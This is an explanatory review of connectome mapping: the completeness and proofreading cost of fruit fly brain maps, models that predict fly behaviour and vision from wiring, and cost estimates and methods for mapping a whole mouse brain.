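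The maps are most complete as lists of neurons. Berg and colleagues found 141,780 neuron nuclei in the male, and 98.9% of them lie in a proofread cell. They also examined every automatically produced fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, so they are unlikely to have missed a large neuron.

As lists of connections, the maps are much less complete. A synapse is useful here only if the neurons on both sides are known. In the female brain-and-cord map, 74% of the sending sides and 23% of the receiving sides belong to identified cells, but only 18% of synapses have identified cells on both sides. In the male map, 40.1% of synapses do. Most of the incomplete connections involve twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. The male map still contains 84.6 million loose fragments, most with very few synapses.

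This matters less for strong connections than for weak ones, because a connection made of many synapses can lose some and still show up. But 18% is low enough to affect fairly strong connections too. Researchers often ignore connections with fewer than five recorded synapses, because the software also detects some synapses that do not exist. If two neurons share 20 synapses, and each synapse has the same independent chance of being recorded, the connection would reach this threshold about 95% of the time when that chance is 40%, but only about 28% of the time when it is 18%. Real losses are not independent, because a missing twig takes all its synapses with it, so these figures are only a rough guide.

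Pooling neurons of the same type recovers much of the lost information. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the relative numbers of synapses between types agreed strongly with those in other maps. Completeness also varies by region. In the hemibrain, it was 85% in the stalk of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, but only 19% in the lateral horn, which handles smells. A missing connection is therefore much better evidence of a real absence in the stalk than in the lateral horn.

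### Half an hour per neuron

At 2,000 hours to a person-year, the reported proofreading effort works out as follows.

| Map | Neurons | Person-years | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | about 25,000 | over 50 | about 4 |
| FlyWire (2024) | 139,255 | 33 | 0.47 |
| Female brain and nerve cord (2026) | 155,916 | 38.6 | 0.50 |
| Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | about 166,700 | 44 | 0.53 |

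The labour per neuron fell about eightfold between the hemibrain and FlyWire and has not visibly fallen since, though both claims need some qualification.

Anatomy accounts for part of the early fall. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes and are short, while the hemibrain consists mostly of central brain, where neurons are about three times as long. Dividing the hours by the length of fibre roughly corrects for this. FlyWire's neurons total about 149 metres, which comes to around 440 hours per metre. If the hemibrain's 25,000 neurons had the average length of FlyWire's central-brain neurons, they would total about 53 metres, or nearly 1,900 hours per metre. The labour per metre would then have fallen about fourfold. Even that may overstate the fall, because the hemibrain team also worked on many neurons that were cut off by the edge of the block and are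 not included in the 25,000.

The flat stretch afterwards is harder to interpret, because the teams stopped at different points. The female brain-and-cord map took about as much labour per neuron as the male one but has less than half its share of completed connections. It also counts some neurons that people had only roughly proofread. Stopping later would have taken much more labour. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated that raising the share of attached receiving sites in FlyWire from 44.7% to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. The male team estimated that one person could proofread about 200 fragments a day. At that rate, the job would take 14 person-years, over 40% of the labour that went into the whole FlyWire map.

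Publication dates are also a poor guide to the technology each team had, because the projects overlapped. Januszewski and Jain report that work on the male map was already under way when the hemibrain came out in 2020. The workforces differed too. The female brain-and-cord map had 155 proofreaders, who averaged three months of full-time work each over about 3.5 years. The 29 people on the male map averaged a year and a half each, and almost all of them had worked on earlier maps.

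Labelling probably adds to these totals, because all four teams describe their figures as proofreading effort. Berg and colleagues estimated theirs from the proofreading team's edit logs and task records. Specialists from Cambridge and Janelia, the American research campus that led the project, then examined every neuron again as they assigned its type. The half hour therefore seems to cover correcting a neuron's shape but not labelling it.

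The time saved compared with earlier methods is larger, though less certain. The 2022 review *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* put the proofreading effort for the central brain, about 40,000 neurons, at roughly 2,000 person-years before the recent advances and about 30 after them. That is a fall from about 100 hours per neuron to an hour and a half. The 2,000 figure must be an estimate, since nobody finished a fly's central brain with the earlier methods. If it is roughly right, most of the gain had come by the time FlyWire was complete.

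### Autoproof

In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues used proofreaders' corrections from the male project to train a network for one of the project's most repetitive tasks, deciding whether two neighbouring pieces belong to the same neuron. The network received the image around the proposed join and the outlines of the two pieces. The team trained it on 40,000 human decisions and tested it on another 20,000. Adding information about the pieces' overall shapes and synaptic partners helped slightly.

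Only a fifth of the proposed joins in the test were correct, so proofreaders had been spending most of their time on rejections. Among 1,000 such proposals, 200 would be correct. At the setting Huang and colleagues chose, the network would select 200 proposals, 180 of them correct. A person who checked only these would find 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the decisions, and would still reject the 20 bad ones. The claim that Autoproof delivers 90% of the value at 80% less cost is based on this result. The team calculated the saving from the test scores and did not time anyone working this way, so the saving holds only if the selected proposals take no longer to judge than the rest. The paper's conclusion gives a 20% reduction in time, which contradicts its results and appears to be a mistake.

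The team relied more on the network for about a million loose fragments, each with 10 to 100 synapses, that nobody would otherwise have examined. The network proposed where to attach them, and the software accepted 200,000 of its proposals without human review. People had first checked a sample of 2,000 proposals, and the team set the acceptance threshold so that it expected fewer than 3% of the accepted ones to be wrong. That allows for up to 6,000 false attachments in the finished map, though each involves only a small fragment. At 200 fragments a day, the same work would have taken one person about four years. The attachments raised the proportion of synapses with known neurons on both sides by 1.3 percentage points.

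Autoproof repairs splits. The team also tried to find merges automatically, by looking for pieces whose release sites seemed to use different transmitters, but the transmitter predictions were too unreliable. Huang and colleagues don't expect automatic segmentation to replace human proofreading soon. Google has since improved its segmentation system, PATHFINDER, by adding synthetic neurons to the training data, but Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that verifying and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

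## The fruit fly: from wiring to function

The fly maps give a synapse count and a probable sign for each connection, but they don't give the strength of a single synapse or how easily and quickly each neuron responds. To predict brain activity from the wiring, researchers have to get those values elsewhere. One 2024 paper took standard values from earlier studies and used the same ones for every neuron. Another 2024 paper used a computer to search for values that would let the network detect motion, as the fly's visual system does.

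### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. Spikes are the brief electrical pulses many neurons use to signal. In the model, incoming excitation raises a neuron's voltage, which otherwise leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets to the resting level.

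Let *v* be the voltage above rest in millivolts, *g* the drive from incoming signals, and *t* the time in milliseconds. The model is then

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

The voltage *v* moves towards *g*, while *g* fades within a few milliseconds. Each spike from another neuron raises *g* by 0.275 for every synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. The neuron fires when *v* reaches 7. With these values, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

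Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. No neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement, and all ten became active in the model when its sugar sensors fired. The activity stayed local, with even the strongest stimulation activating only 455 neurons, although short paths connect almost any pair of neurons in the fly's brain, much as in the worm's. A separate analysis, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, similarly found that the fly's simulated activity is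 best described in terms of small, independent groups of neurons, but experiments on living flies have yet to confirm this.

For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved. It moved for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would move it, and for 4 of the 95 that the model had predicted would not. The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. A more informative result is that the model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false positive.

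Some of the model's predictions were new to biologists, who had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though less completely than bitter-sensing neurons did. When the researchers activated Ir94e neurons in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis in response to weak sugar, but strong sugar still triggered the response. Activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response even to strong sugar.

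The grooming test shows why a simulation can predict neural activity better than a count of synapses. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make the fly clean its antennae, partly through an interneuron called aBN1. One group of these neurons, JO-CE, has 103 synapses onto aBN1, and another, JO-F, has 78. From the counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate aBN1. The model predicted that only JO-CE would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three lets JO-F activate aBN1 in the simulation, but nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

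Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the 106-type screen. The model failed to reproduce the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting them changes nothing. The model also failed for Usnea, a neuron that probably depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Some results depend on the model's assumption that glutamate always inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. When Shiu and colleagues reversed this assumption, the inhibitory effects of bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared.

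### Training a model to see motion

The fly's optic lobe contains two well-studied families of motion-detecting neurons. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, and each family has four subtypes, one for each cardinal direction. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could reproduce these responses without using recordings of neural activity.

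They combined partial maps of the optic lobe into a repeating pattern of 64 cell types, with 45,669 neurons in all. Many neurons in this region don't spike, so the model gives each one a smoothly changing voltage *V*:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *V*<sub>rest</sub> + sum of the inputs

Each input is the product α × *s* × *N* × *f*(*V*<sub>sender</sub>). *N* is the number of synapses and *s* is the sign, +1 or −1, both known from data. The function *f* equals the sender's voltage when it is positive and zero otherwise. The unknowns are α, the strength of one synapse; τ, which sets how slowly the neuron responds; and *V*<sub>rest</sub>, the neuron's resting level.

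Neurons of the same type share τ and *V*<sub>rest</sub>, and all connections from one type to another share α. One large cell type has separate values in two regions, so there are 65 values each for τ and *V*<sub>rest</sub> and 604 synapse strengths (α), for a total of 734 free parameters. Without a connectome, the researchers would have needed well over a million.

To find the 734 values, the researchers showed the model clips from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true movement at every point is available. A small second network estimated the movement from the model's activity. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Standard training then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the error in these estimates. The researchers repeated this to get 50 models with the same wiring but different parameters.

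They compared the results with 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The ensemble's median prediction was right for all 32, and the best-performing single model was right for 30. The ensemble also identified T4 cells as motion detectors for bright edges and T5 cells as motion detectors for dark edges, and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding them do not detect motion.

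T4 neurons in the model also detect motion by a mechanism that agrees with experiments. The subtype that prefers upward motion, for example, receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. The wiring shows where the two inputs come from, and the delay comes from the trained parameters.

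The models needed both the detailed wiring and training to predict activity accurately. With the full wiring and random parameters, they still predicted light and dark preferences well but direction preferences poorly. Trained models built only from which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Recordings outside the motion pathway are less encouraging. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports on a comparison by Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University, who found that cell types with partly similar wiring did not necessarily respond alike. Large neurons also did not have correspondingly large visual fields, although many models assume they do. Clandinin thinks such models give a "sketch" of a region but are unreliable for individual cells. In the same article, John Tuthill of the University of Washington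 notes that most published models concern simple functions that recordings had already explained.

Predicting a cell's function before anyone has recorded its activity is a harder test. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of six cell types in the optic lobe to predict that they detect the orientation of edges, as part of a circuit for seeing shapes. He left the prediction for others to test.

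### One diagram, two behaviours

Even a perfect wiring diagram can be compatible with very different patterns of activity. Suppose that neurons A and B inhibit each other through ten synapses in each direction, and that both receive a steady input of 10. Each neuron's activity settles at 10 minus the inhibition it receives, or at zero if the result is negative. The diagram shows how many synapses there are and that they are inhibitory, but not how strong each one is, so it doesn't determine where the neurons settle.

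If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, the ten together subtract half of the other neuron's activity. Both neurons then settle at about 6.7, since 10 − 0.5 × 6.7 is about 6.7, whichever was more active at the start. If each synapse has a strength of 0.2, the ten subtract twice the other neuron's activity. Whichever neuron starts ahead then suppresses the other, and they settle at 10 and 0. This second circuit is a switch that stores which neuron started ahead. A recording from A alone would distinguish the two circuits. If A settles at 6.7, B is at 6.7 too, and if A settles at 10, B is silent.

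Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (*Nature Neuroscience*). They simulated a "teacher" network, representing a real brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, even when the networks performed a specific task. But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity (their abstract for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, 2024), and the theory can indicate which neurons to record first.

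The 50 visual models behave much like the two-neuron example. They fell into three groups. T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in the first group, downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so a researcher could hardly choose between up and down by performance, but one recording would be enough to choose. The upward and downward groups also differ in whether two of T4c's input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, prefer light or dark. Keeping only the models with the correct direction for T4c makes both inputs correct as well.

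Sparse wiring reduces the ambiguity because it leaves fewer unknown connection strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. Using the connections but not their strengths, they predicted each network's activity. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of possible connections and 0.38 for those with 80%. These networks had no loops, so the result may not apply to circuits such as the two-neuron switch, which depends on a loop.

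### Testing real wiring against shuffled wiring

Researchers often defend a connectome model by showing that it works better with the real wiring than with a scrambled version. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar sensors in their feeding model, MN9 became active in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. In the preprint *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) argues that this kind of comparison can be unfair, because modellers usually adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works and then give the scrambled wiring the same values. The objection applies to the feeding model, since its one free parameter was set using MN9's response with the real wiring.

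Liu compares three protocols. In P1, the usual practice, the modeller tunes the unmeasured properties on the real wiring and uses the same values for the scrambled wiring, which favours the real wiring. In P2, the modeller removes this advantage by tuning the properties separately for each wiring. P3 is the same as P2, except that the modeller may use only values consistent with independent measurements of the animal.

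In a model of learning in the mushroom body, the protocol determined whether the real wiring scored higher or lower than the scrambled wiring. The mushroom body's Kenyon cells respond to odours and pass signals to output neurons, and dopamine neurons weaken these connections when a reward or punishment arrives. The model learned 60 odours in sequence and was scored on how accurately it retained them. Liu made the scrambled version by shuffling the Kenyon cells' outputs among the three subtypes of cell. The real wiring scored nine percentage points higher under both P1 and P2, and nine points lower under P3.

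The reversal depends on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. These cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells, but experiments suggest that they are the most excitable, so their share of the active ones should be higher. P3 allows only shares above 17.7%. The real-wiring model seldom learns well in that range, so a modeller who tunes it until it learns will tend to choose a share of 17.7% or less, which conflicts with the experimental evidence.

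Imaging of living flies gives a more exact value. An odour activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, compared with 10% and 7% of the other two subtypes. Combined with the map's cell counts, these rates mean that α′β′ cells make up about 44% of all active cells. Around this value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 parameter settings, while the shuffled version did so in 34%. Real flies do learn about odours, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something, not that the fly's wiring is bad for learning. The P3 result also depends on only a few settings in which the real-wiring model works, although a repeat with new settings gave the same reversal.

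Other claims held up:

| Claim tested | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cell outputs help learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment help learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The wiring of the head-direction circuit helps it hold a heading | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no independent data |

Positive numbers favour the real wiring. The head-direction row compares it with a rewiring of the whole circuit.

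Liu also ran a control on the visual models by rotating all their connections by 180 degrees. The rotated network can detect motion almost as well as the original if its readout is rotated too. Yet under P1, the rotated wiring did worse in all 50 models than wiring whose spatial pattern had been destroyed. A good wiring can therefore score badly under P1 because the parameters were trained on a different one. For five of the best models, the median error was 7.01 with the rotated wiring and 5.25 with the real wiring. Predicting no movement would score 5.77, so the trained models are only modestly better at the task than that baseline, which makes their agreement with recordings more surprising.

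### The head-direction ring

The head-direction circuit is among the best examples of wiring that explains a function. Biologists had recorded a patch of activity, called a bump, that moves around a ring of neurons like a compass needle as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness, so the circuit must store the heading without visual input.

The wiring fits this closely. Liu inferred each compass neuron's position on the ring from its connections alone, without using inhibition. Inhibition then turned out to be strongest between neurons on opposite sides of the ring, as one would expect if the bump has to suppress activity elsewhere. Other neurons on the left and right move the bump around the ring when the fly turns.

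In simulations with 400 settings of the unmeasured properties, the real circuit held a bump in 42%. When Liu shuffled all the connections, the circuit never held one. Two shuffles that each broke only one part of the circuit left it holding a bump in 10% and 5% of settings. The wiring makes a compass possible but doesn't guarantee one, because whether the real circuit held a bump depended mainly on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

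### FlyHack

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), another preprint, applied tests from AI interpretability to Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models of the fly visual system. Because it studied models, only some of its results bear on real flies. The models suit such tests because their parts have biological names and a researcher can switch off any part.

Dhawan searched each model for a small set of cell types that could detect motion. The search kept 21 types active, including T4, T5 and the light receptors, and added up to 15 others, one at a time. It succeeded if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept roughly the directional tuning they had in the full model. This happened in only 25 of the 50 models. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 successful sets, but much of the rest varied. When Dhawan instead kept the motion pathways that anatomists have described, only 4 of the 50 models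 met the criterion.

A failed search doesn't prove that no small set exists, because adding the best type at each step can miss good combinations. The criterion is also lenient. It doesn't require responses of a realistic size, and when Dhawan added that requirement for six of the successful sets, only two still passed. It doesn't compare the model with a fly either, and across the ensemble only 190 of 400 T4 and T5 cells preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the biological one. Lappalainen and colleagues reported their main comparisons for the ten best models, which Dhawan also found closer to biology than the rest.

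Dhawan also tested a shortcut that interpretability researchers use. Removing every connection in turn is too slow in a large network, so they estimate each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change. The fly model has only 604 type-to-type connections, so Dhawan could check the estimates against actual removals in ten models. "Removal" can mean setting a connection's signal to zero or replacing it with its average. When the estimate and the experiment both used averages, their rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation fell to 0.13 when the estimate assumed zeros instead. Even the matched estimate found only about 13 of the 20 most important connections.

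Dhawan also tested the models on an illusion in which real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients. This response depends on T4 and T5. For each of the pattern's two orientations, three of the 50 models gave the right direction, but none was right for both, even though the models had matched many recordings of T4 and T5.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly controlled by a model of a fly's brain. The company's chief executive called this "a real uploaded animal", as quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Carboncopies responded to the publicity by calling for clear standards for claims about brain emulation.

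Eon claimed less in its own technical post, which described how it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The brain model is probably Shiu and colleagues' model of feeding and grooming. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the size of Eon's brain model as over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which matches Shiu and colleagues' figures, and their paper lists Eon as one author's present address.

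FlyWire's map does not include the nerve cord, and critics asked how this brain could control the legs without a model of it. Shiu and colleagues had chosen to model feeding partly because the neurons that carry commands to the body were incomplete in that map. Something other than the mapped wiring therefore had to turn the brain's output into leg movements.

*The digital sphinx*, a preprint released two weeks after Eon's announcement, describes a simulated fly's body controlled by a network based on the worm's connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents it as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. The worm network learned to move the body through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. The Decoder describes Eon's approach as an alternative to such methods, so the preprint doesn't show how Eon's fly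 works. But it does show that lifelike movement is very weak evidence that the network behind it resembles a fly's brain. The best evidence for the brain model is still that Shiu and colleagues checked its predictions about feeding and grooming in living flies.

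## The mouse brain: what the next map would cost

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. The best guide to the work involved is a block of about one cubic millimetre, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain, from the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) mapped this block and recorded the activity of many of its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reported more than 200,000 cells and about 524 million synapses in the block.

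### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

An automated machine cut the block into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days. People watched it in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices.

When the software that traced the neurons assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, it was right 99% of the time. It was much less reliable on axons, which send signals and are usually longer and thinner. This was especially true for excitatory neurons, so most of the labour went into extending axons that the software had cut short.

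Because the dendrites were already accurate, correcting a neuron's axon was enough to identify most of its targets. One corrected neuron had 1,412 outgoing synapses, and 1,053 of them led to a cell body without further work. The other 359 led to loose fragments.

Even so, people had corrected only a small part of the map. The larger of its two sections has 84,035 individually segmented neurons. Proofreaders had worked on the axons of 1,433 of them (1.7%), and many of those axons were still incomplete. For a study of wiring and activity, proofreaders traced every branch of 85 excitatory neurons (about 0.1%) within the section.

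Each long axon in the mouse cortex needed between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader could make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week. At 500 a week, one axon takes between a day and two weeks, compared with half an hour for a whole fly neuron. Many neurons elsewhere in the mouse brain are smaller, so this comparison exaggerates the difference for the brain as a whole.

### Recording and mapping the same neurons

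The fly researchers had to combine wiring from one animal with recordings from others, but MICrONS obtained both from the same mouse. Before researchers cut the tissue, the mouse watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated patterns while a microscope recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons. The mouse carried a gene that made these neurons glow when active. The recordings do not include inhibitory neurons.

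The researchers then had to find each recorded neuron in the electron microscope images. They used blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks to line up the two sets of images, and experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for nearly 30,000 neurons. Where these matches could be compared with the experts', 89% were the same.

Under a rule called "like-to-like", neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other. Earlier studies had found evidence for it in smaller samples. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's response to any video, so they could compare neurons' responses to far more videos than the mouse had seen. They then checked which neurons were connected. According to Bae and colleagues, the rule holds across layers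 of the cortex and between visual areas. Showing this required both the wiring and the recordings. But the rule is a statistical tendency, and it doesn't explain how the cortex recognises anything.

### The budget for a whole brain

The most widely cited budget comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical research charity. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapted the report's figures as follows.

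| Step | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | about $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning and segmenting the images | about $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the same range for proofreading and $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running continuously for five years. It estimates that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but on these figures its share runs from about 86% at the bottom of the range to 95% at the top. Storage could add to the total, since Payne also reports that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

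The total of roughly $8–22 billion is about $115 to $315 per neuron. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* estimates that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The mouse budget therefore doesn't depend on a further fall in the cost per neuron, though it may depend on a fall in the cost per millimetre of fibre.

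Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Finishing in 15 years would take nearly 7,000 people working full time, compared with the 29 proofreaders on the male fly map. The fly projects provide two checks on this estimate. At half an hour per neuron, 70 million neurons would take 17,500 person-years, which is almost certainly too low because mouse neurons are larger. Payne describes the mouse brain as about 6,500 times the size of the fly's, presumably by volume, which gives each mouse neuron about 13 times as much tissue. Scaling by size instead, FlyWire's 33 person-years become about 215,000. Wellcome's estimate lies between the two, at nearly three hours per neuron.

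### Faster microscopes

SmartEM speeds up imaging by scanning each slice quickly and using a neural network to find places where the rough image would probably cause a tracing error. The microscope then rescans only those places more slowly. In tests on mouse cortex, its developers reported scanning up to about seven times faster.

This would shorten the schedule much more than it would reduce the budget. If the full gain applied to Wellcome's plan, the same 20 microscopes could finish in under nine months instead of five years. But cutting a $300 million imaging bill to a seventh would save only 1% to 3% of the total cost.

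The plan also depends on faster microscopes than MICrONS had. MICrONS used five microscopes for six months, or 2.5 microscope-years, to image about a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a brain 500 times as large would take 1,250 microscope-years, while Wellcome's plan allows 100. The plan may therefore need some of SmartEM's gain, or similar gains from other methods, just to meet its existing budget.

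### Fewer errors to correct

Since most of the money goes on proofreading, better segmentation should save much more. PATHFINDER, Google's system, starts with many small pieces of neuron and searches for the best way to join them. A neural network called SHAPE checks whether each joined piece looks like part of a real neuron. PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes about a tenth as many errors tracing axons in mouse cortex as the previous best method.

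SHAPE learns from real fragments and from false ones, which the developers make by joining pieces of two different neurons. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) trained another network to produce synthetic false fragments. The network gradually moves a random cloud of points into the shape of a fragment. The researchers generated 126 million synthetic fragments and used them for a tenth of SHAPE's false examples. Errors fell 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon. A larger share of synthetic examples gave worse results.

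These error rates were measured by comparing the output with a version that people had proofread. At the better rate, an axon has an error about every 1.3 millimetres. The longest excitatory axon in MICrONS measured 18.9 millimetres, and PATHFINDER would be expected to make about 14 errors in an axon of that length. Axons in MICrONS typically needed 100 or more edits, although the two projects used different images.

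Rieger and colleagues estimate that their 4.4% improvement would save up to 157 person-years of labour on a whole mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, the remaining work would take about 3,400 person-years, a small fraction of Wellcome's figure. Most of the difference could come from assumptions about how long each correction takes. Rieger and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains several kilometres of fibre. If the figure is four kilometres and the brain is 500 cubic millimetres, PATHFINDER would leave about 1.5 billion errors. Correcting them in 3,400 person-years would allow 16 seconds for each. At the MICrONS pace of about five minutes per edit, the same corrections would take about 61,000 person-years.

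Automatic proofreading could shorten the work further. MICrONS used software to make more than 164,000 edits, mainly to remove false merges, which it found by looking for shapes a real neuron would not have. This is an advance on Autoproof, whose developers could not reliably find merges in the fly. People's corrections can also train new tools. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and used them to train a single network to correct both splits and merges.

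### Barcodes for neurons

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before imaging them. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, is developing a method called PRISM, which uses genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of proteins. This combination serves as a barcode along the whole length of the cell. Researchers swell the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its fine structure, then stain for one set of proteins after another. If two separated fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the fibre between them is too faint to trace.

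With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If these were spread evenly over 70 million neurons, about 267 neurons would share each barcode, so a barcode alone would not identify a neuron in a whole brain. It could still usually identify which nearby neuron a fragment belongs to. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any of the 999 wrong ones has the same barcode as the fragment would be about 0.4%. In practice, the chance will be higher because some combinations will be more common than others and some proteins will be hard to detect.

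By December 2024, E11 Bio had shown the method in part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Payne predicted that the cost of a mouse connectome would fall a hundredfold within five years, but this is the developer's own projection. He expects imaging to cost a tenth as much as in the Wellcome budget, and segmentation between a tenth and a hundredth. Even if he is right about both, the cost of proofreading would have to fall by more than 99% for the total to fall a hundredfold. Payne accepts that people will still have to handle some errors that the software misses. If they had to do even 5% of the present proofreading, that alone would cost $350 million to $1 billion.

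### The funded projects

The projects funded so far are mostly preparing for a whole-brain map. The US National Institutes of Health launched several in 2023 through its BRAIN Initiative, and the Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* (2023) describes them as groundwork for mapping entire brains. Google has begun mapping a small part of the mouse brain to test whether its methods can scale up. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a publicly funded programme meant to progress from simpler vertebrates to the mouse.

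The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress had cut the BRAIN Initiative's funding by 40% in 2024, leaving the future of the whole-mouse work uncertain. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, still described whole mammalian brains as far out of reach. In September 2026, Google Research named whole fish brains as the next step.

Wellcome recommends aiming for a complete mouse map within 10 to 15 years. It also calls for many smaller maps of mouse tissue in which researchers have recorded activity, as MICrONS did, or labelled molecules.

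### Can a brain be described but not explained?

Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, doubts that even a complete map would lead to the kind of explanation people usually want. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that evolution has filled brains with accidents and makeshift solutions, so a simple model that people can follow may be very hard to find. They cite the worm, for which no grand synthesis of genes, development, wiring and behaviour has emerged.

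They therefore propose to define understanding by what a model can do. The model should simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate realistic artificial connectomes. Predicting the effects of silencing and cutting is a demanding test, and a model that passed it would be valuable for medicine even if nobody could explain why it worked.

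But these tests don't distinguish understanding from successful imitation. A copy of an artificial neural network's weights passes the first two without explaining the network. Generating realistic wiring is even weaker evidence of understanding. According to Januszewski and Rieger, human experts could not tell MoGen's synthetic fragments from real ones, but MoGen contains no account of what a neuron does.

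Evolution has produced some circuits that are orderly enough to explain. The worm's touch response and the fly's head-direction ring can each be explained in a few sentences, and these explanations predict the effects of interventions. But both circuits are small and have clear functions, and they may be unusually orderly. MICrONS has not yet produced a comparable explanation of the mouse visual cortex, where like-to-like wiring, in which neurons with similar responses connect to each other, is only a general tendency.

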